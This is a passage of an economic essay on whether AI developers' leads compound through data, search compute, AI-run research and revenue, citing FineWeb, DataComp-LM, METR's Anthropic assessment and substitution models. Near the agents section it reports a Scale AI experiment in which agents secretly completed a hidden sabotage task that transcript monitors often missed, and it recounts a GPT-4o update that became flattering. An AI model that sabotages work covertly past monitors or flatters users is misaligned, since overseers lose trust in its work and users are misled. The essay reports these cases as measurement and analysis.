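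Better records could show how much developers spend on search. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log every computing job with its chip-hours and its type, such as research, serving customers or monitoring, and publish totals. They want outsiders to use the totals to verify an agreed slowdown in AI development, and they argue that extra auditing could limit errors to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. They mainly divide computing into research that makes models more capable and everything else, so trials and final runs would still be counted together. But their sample log also records the model and data behind each job, which could let an auditor count the trials separately.

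## Data budgets and what more data buys

Many trials keep the model's design fixed and change only its training text. The developer decides which web pages to keep, which duplicates to remove, and how much code or mathematics to add. It may also license text, hire people to write it, or generate it with another model. Customers supply more data by using the product, which is why people often claim that a popular model will keep pulling ahead.

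### Testing a filter

To test a filter, a developer trains the same small model on filtered and unfiltered text and compares the scores. Hugging Face built FineWeb, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens, from many such comparisons. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe training more than 70 models with 1.7 billion parameters each. To reduce the effect of luck, they trained two models on each version of the data, with different samples of text and different seeds. Training the models took about 80,000 H100-hours, or $160,000 at $2 per chip-hour, slightly more than an eight-chip server supplies in a year.

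FineWeb draws on 96 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive, and many pages appear in several snapshots. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models than removing them across all 96, which left 4 trillion. Models trained on the 4 trillion tokens unexpectedly scored little better than models trained without removing duplicates. In an old snapshot, the text that survived removal across all 96 had more advertisements and keyword lists than the removed text.

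*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports 416 experiments with a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens. The smallest training run took 26 H100-hours, about $52, and the largest took 7,300 H100-hours. The researchers ranked ten ways of selecting data at several model sizes. Results from models with 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results from models with 6.9 billion, and the correlation was 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion. A small developer can therefore learn a good deal about data selection from cheap runs.

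Changing the details of the filter raised the accuracy of 6.9-billion-parameter models on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 35 to 44 percent. The best filter was a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs. It kept the tenth of the pages that most resembled a set of instructions and plain-language explanations, and it beat filters that used a language model to judge each page.

Strict filters suit short training runs better than long ones. Filters like DataComp-LM's remove about 90 percent of the text, which Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, consider a handicap for runs as long as Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens. The DataComp-LM filter left 3.8 trillion tokens, so a run that long would have to go through them about four times. Small developers can filter more strictly because their runs are shorter.

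### Choosing a mixture

After filtering, the developer still has to choose how much text to take from each source, and the best choice depends on how well the text was filtered. When Li, Fang and colleagues replaced a third of their web text with Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources, models trained on weakly filtered web text improved, but those trained on the best-filtered text got worse.

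The usual method is to train many small models on different data mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and pick the mixture with the best predicted performance. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) recounts that an early version, RegMix, trained 512 models to choose among 17 sources. Every trial helps fit the formula, so the developer can choose a mixture it never tried.

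Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, worked out how many trials this takes while developing the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models. Their formula for the loss on a test task is

loss = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

where p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the m sources, and the trials determine c and the a's. The formula needs at least m + 1 trials, and about three times that many gave nearly the best result at every number of sources they tested. For 17 sources that is 54 trials instead of 512.

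Developers also keep adding and revising sources during a project. Chen and colleagues simulated five such changes, ending with 64 sources, and compared ways of updating the mixture. The last column shows how much each method improved 1-billion-parameter models compared with mixing the sources in proportion to their size.

| Method | Trials | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute every share, few trials | 216–272 | 10.8% |
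| Recompute only the sources that changed | 216 | 11.6% |
| Also recompute some related sources | 272 | 12.0% |
| Recompute every share, many trials | 832 | 12.2% |

Tripling the number of trials from 272 to 832 added only 0.2 percentage points, so the gains from tuning mixtures, like those from tuning hyperparameters, seem to approach a ceiling. Running 272 trials at the size Chen and colleagues recommend (30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens) takes about a quarter of the compute of one full 1-billion-parameter run. Their best mixture reached the proportional mixture's final result in a third of the training steps.

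Other methods extract more information from each training run. *RegMix-D* (2026) records each small model's loss throughout training and varies the mixture as training proceeds. With 128 trials, it beat the original RegMix with 512. *Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained one model per source, starting from a common base. To test a mixture, it averaged the models' parameters in that mixture's proportions. This took about 211 billion training tokens, compared with 1,344 billion for 112 separate trials of similar accuracy.

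These methods are better at eliminating bad mixtures than at choosing among good ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared their predictions with the results of 96 models trained on real mixtures. The rank correlation was 0.81 over all 96 but only 0.59 over the best quarter. Researchers also disagree about how small a trial model can be. Chen and colleagues found that models of 15 million parameters or more ranked mixtures much as 1-billion-parameter models did, whereas Reflection AI learned little from models below 500 million. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Chen and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, which can improve before a model can give those answers itself.

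For a large developer, the supply of good text may be a tighter limit than the number of trials. *LinMix* (2026) reports that repeating a source brings diminishing returns after a few passes, and so caps the number of passes. If the cap is k passes, a source with N tokens can fill at most kN/R of a run of R tokens. With four passes, a valuable 1-trillion-token collection can fill 27 percent of the imaginary developer's 15-trillion-token run, but it can fill all of a run a tenth as long. Developers with longer runs therefore have more reason to buy or make data.

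### What bought and generated data costs

Some of these costs are fixed. They stay the same however much the developer trains or however many customers it serves, so a large firm can spread them over more revenue. Others grow with use and weigh about equally on large and small firms.

A data license is mostly a fixed cost. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. That is 43 percent of MiniMax's annual spending on research compute but less than 1 percent of OpenAI's in 2025. It comes to 6 cents per user for a product with a billion users and $6 per user for one with 10 million. A seller could charge small firms less, though, since granting a second license costs almost nothing.

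Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to write and grade training material, said in October 2025 that it paid them about $85 an hour on average. At that rate, ten thousand expert-written examples that take two hours each would cost $1.7 million, before Mercor's fee. A small developer can afford a few hundred examples in one field. But each example improves the model for every customer, so a developer with more customers can justify buying more examples, just as it can justify running more trials.

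A practice environment for reinforcement learning is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an accounting program, with tasks and a way to check the results. Building one is a fixed cost, and every attempt in it takes compute. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is about a quarter of Anthropic's estimated spending on research compute in 2025 and seven times MiniMax's annual total. Of the three kinds of purchased data, environments may therefore favor large developers most, although rivals can buy them from the same suppliers unless a contract is exclusive.

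Producing synthetic data takes compute, and the amount depends heavily on the recipe. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had language models rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, mathematics problems and question-and-answer lists. With most prompts, text from a model of about 1 billion parameters was as useful as text from a 27-billion-parameter model. Their final dataset of 486 billion tokens took about 14,700 H100-hours, or $29,000. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, used a 70-billion-parameter model and took about 352,000 hours, or $704,000.

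If synthetic text makes up 30 percent of the imaginary 15-trillion-token run, generating it would cost about $270,000 at the first rate and $7.9 million at the second, compared with $2 million for the pretraining itself. At either rate, the cost rises in proportion to the length of the run, so a large developer gets no discount for size.

Finding a good recipe for synthetic data takes a fixed amount of compute, however much data the developer then makes with it. Niklaus and colleagues generated more than a trillion tokens in their experiments, over twice the size of the final dataset, and generating the data for a single test took between 8 chip-days and 15 chip-months. Researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 models, using over 100,000 chip-hours, for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). They found that the best share of rewritten text settles at about 30 percent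 but depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. In a smaller test, Niklaus and colleagues got the best scores at 60 to 80 percent. Their scores may also overstate the benefit of synthetic data, because tables followed by questions resemble the reading tests on which the models gained most.

Both groups published their findings, so other developers can skip much of this work. But Penedo and colleagues observe that companies often treat their methods for selecting data as trade secrets. A secret method gives a company an advantage until someone else finds it, and much of the published work suggests that finding a good one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than billions.

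### When customers supply the data

Unlike other data, user data can grow as a result of a developer's lead. A better product attracts more users, the developer learns from their behavior how to improve it, and the improvements attract still more users. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models this loop and distinguishes two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, data from each customer improves the product for all customers, as when drivers' phones improve the traffic predictions in Google Maps. In within-user learning, the product improves only for the customer who supplied the data, as when a thermostat learns one household's habits.

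In the simplest version, set out in their 2020 working paper, an incumbent and an entrant compete on price in every period. A firm's product is worth s + f(N) to customers, where s is its value without any customer data, N is the number of periods in which the firm has already won the market, and f is its learning curve. A firm may sell below cost to win customers whose data will pay off later. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that firms give to the next period relative to the present one. The long-run value of a firm's learning is then

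W = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …]

The firm with the higher s + W wins every period.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the incumbent's data adds 10 units of value, the most it can add. An entrant that starts with no data and gains 2 units per period catches up in five periods. Its W is 7.4, so it wins if its product is at least 2.6 units better without data. If catching up takes 50 periods, its W is only 1.8 and its product must be at least 8.2 units better. Data therefore protects a leader when learning is valuable and slow. An entrant with less data can still win if its own learning curve is steeper or keeps rising for longer.

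The entrant can win in this example because it can subsidize its early customers. If both products had to be free, customers would compare only what the products are worth to them now, and the entrant would need a 10-unit advantage no matter how quickly it could learn. This may matter for chat assistants with free versions, although a developer can still subsidize users by giving them more usage or a more expensive model.

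A lead from across-user learning compounds only while the leader's learning curve is still rising. Once the curve flattens, the lead persists but stops growing. With purely within-user learning, the same condition determines which firm wins a customer, but N now counts that customer's own past use. Existing customers become steadily harder for a rival to win over, but the incumbent's data gives it no advantage with new customers, who have no history with either firm. The winner also earns less than with across-user learning, because customers know they would benefit from a stronger rival and hold out for a better price.

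When a firm learns from both a customer's own data and other customers' data, customers have a reason to choose the product they expect others to choose. The firm learns more about them the longer they stay, so they want a product that will keep improving from other people's data. Expectations alone can then favor one firm. But Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* (2021) that such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, like those of a telephone system.

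### Amazon's forecasts and web search

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) studied Amazon's weekly sales forecasts. A longer sales history for a product improved its forecasts, though by less and less. In most categories, adding more products made almost no difference. Data about one product thus did little to improve forecasts for others, a pattern closer to within-user than to across-user learning. Amazon's forecasts also improved over time for reasons other than the amount of data, probably better models.

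Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Microsoft's logs to measure how Bing's results for a new query improved as the search engine served that query more often. Each time the data doubled, the share of results that users clicked (the click-through rate) rose by roughly the same amount. If Bing had Google's data, about eight times as much as its own, its click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

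They also ran an experiment with 2,354 desktop users to see how people respond to search quality. They paid some Google users to try Bing, and for some of these users a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. These people noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero.

Both links in the loop were therefore weak. The feedback from users to data and back made the effect of other changes on market shares only about 1 percent larger. If some policy raised Bing's share by 10 points, the extra data would add about a tenth of a point. When Allcott and colleagues simulated giving Google's data to Bing, Google's share stayed at 88.9 percent. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant that expects to receive the leader's data may spend less on winning customers now, which is another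 reason for caution about compulsory sharing.

Familiarity mattered more than data to Google's lead in search. A third of the Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks chose to keep using it afterward, many because it was better than they had expected. Google's lead therefore persists partly because its users have never tried Bing.

Allcott and colleagues call the data-sharing estimate speculative. It relies on new queries, which may benefit differently than established ones do, and it leaves out other advantages of size, such as a larger index of the web. They repeated the simulation with the largest response to quality that their experiment allowed, and the effects were still small.

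### Chat and coding assistants

Developers do not seem to have published a comparable curve showing how much each doubling of user data improves a chat or coding assistant. The available evidence shows that user data can change a model, but not that this gives a leader a growing advantage.

Cursor, the maker of a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. Autocomplete suits this kind of training because users respond to each suggestion quickly, and their responses are a fairly reliable signal of its quality. But Cursor compared the new model with an old one, which doesn't show how much the improvement depended on the amount of user data. A rival with a tenth of the users might have achieved nearly the same.

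Feedback on chat is harder to use. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said the changes had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Similarly, training on Arena data in Singh and colleagues' experiment raised the model's win rate on Arena prompts without improving its general knowledge.

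OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, so a company that sells mainly to businesses may have high revenue but relatively little user data to train on.

The findings about search engines apply only partly to AI assistants. Bing learned mainly from repeated searches for the same thing, while conversations with an assistant are longer and more varied. A language model can apply what it learns from one conversation to many others, so learning across users could be stronger than in search. But a developer of assistants can buy expert examples and practice environments or generate synthetic text, while an entrant in search had no good substitute for clicks. These substitutes make the entrant's learning curve steeper, which reduces the leader's protection in Hagiu and Wright's model.

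Users of assistants may also respond more to quality than Google's users did. Cursor and several other coding tools let programmers switch between models from different developers in a menu. Easy switching helps a developer gain more users when it improves its model, but it also lets a rival with a better model quickly take those users and their data.

Amazon's forecasts are a closer parallel for assistants that remember a user's preferences or a company's code. Such memory can help a developer keep its customers by making them reluctant to leave, even if it doesn't improve the assistant for anyone else. A rival could still compete on equal terms for people who have never used an assistant, and could make it easier for others to switch by letting them import their history.

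## AI systems that run the search

A lead could also compound without help from customers. If a developer's best model can do research, the developer can use it to look for the next model, which should be even better at research.

### How an agent searches

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a computer by reading files, writing code, running programs and reading their output. To use one for model search, a developer gives it a training program, a compute budget and a way to score results. The agent proposes a change, such as a new way of lowering the learning rate, and edits the code. It then runs a trial, reads the score, keeps or discards the change and proposes another. Zoph and Le's architecture search ran a similar loop in 2016, but the network that proposed designs chose from a fixed set of parts and learned only from scores. A language-model agent starts with knowledge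 of published research and can rewrite any line of the program.

Agents save researchers' time, which matters more when a trial's compute is cheap. Suppose each trial takes $5,000 of compute and $1,000 of an engineer's time. If an agent did the engineer's work for free, the same budget would pay for only 20 percent more trials. If the compute cost $50, as in the cheapest data-filtering experiments, and the engineer's time still cost $1,000, the agent would let the same budget pay for 21 times as many trials.

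### Searches that agents have run

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the best-known early system, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. A user supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose changes to some of the best versions so far, and the system runs the new versions and stores the ones that score well. One of its searches sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1 percent. That would save the imaginary developer $20,000 on its $2 million pretraining run. On a run that cost as much as GPT-4.5, roughly $390 million, it would save nearly $4 million. The search costs the same in both cases, so a large developer has more reason to run it.

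*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presented ASI-Arch, a system that searched for new forms of attention that use less computation on long texts. Its agents ran 1,773 experiments on small models in about 20,000 chip-hours, or 11 chip-hours and roughly $23 per experiment. Liu and colleagues counted 106 designs that beat the best human ones, and the count rose in proportion to the compute.

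That straight line is weaker evidence than it looks. If 6 percent of proposals beat a fixed bar, the number that beat it grows in proportion to the number of trials, even if the agent learns nothing. The best design, which is the one a developer would use, improves much more slowly unless the distribution of design quality has a heavy tail. Some of the 106 designs probably also beat the bar by luck.

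In 2026 agents did much better on tasks with a clear score. *When AI builds itself* describes a test that Anthropic repeats for every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible without changing what it computes. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code evidently left a lot of room for improvement, so the result does not mean that Anthropic could speed up its own training nearly as much.

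In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, probably around ten times as many hours as the two people spent. Their compute cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. People had chosen the problem and the scoring rule. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases, so agents' discoveries, like people's, still need to be tested at scale.

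FrontierML, a benchmark that Induction Labs published in October 2026, measures how agents perform on different budgets. For its 21 long machine-learning tasks, an agent gets 12 hours on an ordinary computer and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on compute and data. Its score depends on tests it hasn't seen. On the smallest budget, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a score of 45.4. The $50 budget raised that to 52.4 and the $200 budget to 58.8, according to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, went from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200.

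Each doubling of the budget added about 3 points to the Claude model's score, and the gain had not begun to shrink at $200. Kimi gained about 1 point per doubling, so the gap between the two models grew from 20 points to 29. In this test, the better agent gained more from extra money. But the budgets are tiny compared with a developer's, and agents may spend them on answers from other models as well as on trials. Agents trained a new model or added newly trained parts to an existing one in only 28 percent of attempts.

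Agents have done less well when they must also decide what is worth testing. In a separate benchmark from Synthetic Sciences, also called FrontierML, agents get 12 hours with Nvidia H100 chips and design their own experiments and measures of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that all five models tested on the 25 tasks fell short of the target. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a different test, InnovationEval, and concluded from early evidence that AI can't yet automate AI research and development.

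There are also signs that models' judgment is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, the results show improvement between models but don't show that models have better judgment than researchers.

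A developer that delegates its search to AI agents also has to check their work. EconoTimes describes an experiment at Scale AI in which researchers told agents to train a successor model and secretly carry out a second task. In 36 percent of 374 runs, the agent carried out the secret task without spoiling the main one. Monitors that read the agents' transcripts caught 56 to 81 percent of the successful attempts. The agents were following instructions, so the experiment measures how easily sabotage could escape notice, not how often it happens.

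### How much of Anthropic's research AI does

Anthropic has published more than other developers about AI's role in its research. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its software. In September the company said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is one of three measures that Anthropic proposed to help outsiders follow the pace of AI development. AI-driven research used only about 12 percent of research compute in the week Anthropic reported. If the two figures cover comparable work, Claude mostly leads smaller experiments, and people still direct the ones that need the most chips.

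The effect on productivity is harder to measure. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this overstates the gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one strict reading of such a number, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but staff who worked four times as fast. The post considers a fourfold speedup in that sense very unlikely.

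Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much research output grows when AI helps researchers produce more code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, then under a standard economic formula output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times the code then means 2.8 times the output. But AI-written code may be wordier, and if it takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the estimate falls to around 2. Researchers may also write code of little value that they would not have written before. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 times the output, and stresses that other people at METR disagree.

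### METR's assessment

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR studied Anthropic by reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and by holding about 15 interviews. The work required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

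The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

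Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

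An index also has no natural unit, so a point may be easier to gain near the top of the scale than near the bottom. If it is, steady research will look like acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It called this guess substantially uncertain and thought that other causes had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence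 had been redacted. It said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its progress also rose during the year. In April it said AI was well short of doubling its pace, and by September, according to Mowshowitz, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. In its stock-listing filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

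### AI or more compute

Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That leaves the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it deserves much of the credit. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

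Labor here includes work by AI. If AI doubles the labor of Anthropic's researchers and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. There are also twice as many ideas to test, which makes an extra chip-hour more valuable. Its value in the formula is proportional to (labor ÷ compute)^0.55, so it rises by 46 percent too. A developer that had the right amount of compute before now has too little. If the price stays the same, it should add compute until the value of an extra chip-hour falls back to its original level, which happens when compute has also doubled. The added compute speeds up progress by another factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, so progress is twice as fast overall (1.46 × 1.37 ≈ 2).

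On a logarithmic scale, labor provides 55 percent of that doubling and compute 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percentage points to AI, which is less than half of the total, and 36 to compute. The other 20 are still due to other causes.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get more compute without paying more for each additional chip-hour, and that it did so promptly. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives Tadepalli's response to doubts about both assumptions. For AI to get 80 percent of the credit split between AI and compute, the price of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Greenblatt's formula gives nearly the same numbers, 2.4-fold and 31 percent.

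Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of whether the adjustment happened. Compute had to grow all along to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, so only growth beyond the usual trend can explain a faster pace. Kwa puts the usual growth at threefold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If compute for experiments grew at the same rate, it reached about 1.3 times what the usual trend would give, enough to speed up progress by 12 percent. That is well below the 37 percent in the example and favors METR's higher estimate of AI's share. But the accounts include the cost of serving customers. Anthropic also spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half, partly on expensive short-term contracts, so Tadepalli may be closer to the truth for the most recent months.

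Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If AI had not produced more ideas to test, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the compute, so METR could fairly credit AI with both. The distinction matters to a rival, because one that gets the same AI but can't afford more chips speeds up by a factor of 1.46, while a developer that can afford them speeds up by a factor of 2.

### Can researchers replace compute?

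Greenblatt's formula includes an assumption about how well labor can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which a developer raises its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor. When the elasticity is high, labor and compute are substitutes, and a team short of chips can compensate by choosing its trials more carefully. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon run out of useful work while they wait for results.

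In Greenblatt's formula the elasticity is exactly 1. The general version, for an elasticity σ other than 1, is

progress ∝ (0.55 × labor^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The next table applies it to a developer whose labor grows while its compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Speedup with 2× labor | With 10× labor | With 100× labor | Labor needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
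| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 11× |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 3.5× |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 35.4 | 3.1× |

The elasticity has little effect on the speedup from a small increase in labor, but it almost entirely determines the speedup from a hundredfold increase. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labor can speed up progress more than 2.2-fold.

Cotra estimates that AI must have multiplied Anthropic's research labor much more than twofold. A model's capability depends on both its training compute and the methods researchers discover. If the two had contributed equally to past progress and training compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. If labor and experiment compute are equally important and the elasticity is 1, labor must grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.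 Cotra raises the figure to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times. But the squaring applies only if experiment compute stays on its old path. If Anthropic expanded it in step with labor, as Tadepalli supposes, an increase of 2 to 3 times would be enough, before any allowance for harder discoveries.

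Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite results from two ways of counting compute. When they counted research compute, the elasticity was about 2.6, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. When they counted the number of experiments the size of a leading model that the compute could support, it was about zero, which makes them complements.

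A simplified example shows how the same behavior can support both. Suppose the price of a chip-hour halves while leading models come to need ten times as many chip-hours, and a developer responds by using ten times as much compute per researcher. This looks like a strong response to a lower price if compute is counted in chip-hours. But the price of a full-size experiment has risen fivefold, and the developer still runs as many per researcher as before, as if it had no way to replace them.

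Whether compute or the number of large experiments is the better measure depends on how far small trials can stand in for large ones. Compute suits hyperparameter tuning with μTransfer, where trials can stay small, while the number of large experiments matters more for new architectures. The staff METR interviewed seem to be running into a limit of this kind. According to Barlark, one said that code no longer held them back, only ideas and compute. The data also cover only four companies over ten years, and no period when AI did much of the research.

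### When the loop accelerates

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes two camps. One expects AI systems to find better algorithms, which make smarter AI systems, which find still better algorithms, until years of progress happen in a single year. The other accepts that research will speed up but expects this feedback loop to stop because discoveries get harder or compute runs short.

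The disagreement is about which grows faster, the speed of research or the work needed for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose AI does nearly all the research labor, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With fixed compute and an elasticity of 1, each doubling then makes research 1.46 times as fast. If each doubling also takes 1.3 times as much work as the last, and one takes 12 months, the next two take 10.7 and 9.5 months, and the loop accelerates. If each takes 1.6 times as much work, the doublings take 12, 13.1 and 14.3 months, and the loop slows down.

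So the loop accelerates when each improvement speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one. If compute grows in proportion to AI labor, research speed doubles with each doubling of AI labor, and the loop accelerates even in the harder case. Acceleration is harder to sustain when compute and labor are complements. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and fixed compute, the speedup approaches its ceiling, and the loop eventually slows however good the AI becomes.

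A one-time doubling of the pace, like the one METR estimates, does not settle which case applies. Cotra notes that the human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising just to maintain the new pace. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

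### Faster research and a wider gap

Faster research at the leading developer does not necessarily increase its lead. Suppose a leader is one year ahead of a rival advancing at the same speed, and both then double their pace by using equally good AI. The rival now needs six months instead of twelve to reach the leader's current position, so the lead has halved in time, although the distance between their models is unchanged. If only the leader doubles its pace, that distance grows within a year from one year of progress at the old speed to two.

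For the lead to compound through AI research, the leader's model must therefore be better at research than any model its rivals can use, and this advantage must grow with the lead. Leading developers do use some models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview before the company announced it. Suppose the leader's unreleased model multiplies research labor by 3.5 and the best model a rival can rent multiplies it by 2.5. By Greenblatt's formula, the leader speeds up by a factor of 1.99 and the rival by a factor of 1.66, so the leader moves 20 percent faster with the same staff and compute. The leader loses this advantage once the rival can use an equally good model, unless the leader has a better one by then. The delay between internal use and release therefore matters as much as the model's quality.

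Even if all developers had equal access to AI, they would still have unequal compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. The table shows how much faster a developer makes progress than a rival with the same labor but a tenth of the compute, before and after AI multiplies both firms' labor by 100.

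| Elasticity | Advantage at the start | Advantage with 100× labor for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 9.0× |
| 1 | 2.8× | 2.8× |
| 2 | 3.9× | 1.4× |

If labor and compute are complements, giving everyone the same excellent AI makes the richer developer's advantage in speed much larger, because chips become the only scarce input. If they are substitutes, the advantage nearly disappears. Whitfill and Wu's two results therefore imply opposite forecasts for small developers. The table probably overstates how well the small developer would do, because AI systems that do research also need chips, and a firm with a tenth of the compute can run fewer of them.

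There is little direct evidence so far that research by AI systems has widened the gap. METR's estimate is higher for Anthropic's models alone than for all developers' models together, which could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead. But METR's explanations for the difference concern how well the benchmarks measure Anthropic's models, and a year of scores from one company is too short a record to show which explanation is right.

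## Revenue, capital and the number of competitors

A lead can also compound through revenue. A developer with a better model earns more from it, spends some of the earnings on compute, and uses the compute to find a better model next time. This can happen even if the developer learns nothing from its users' data and AI does none of its research.

### The condition for compounding

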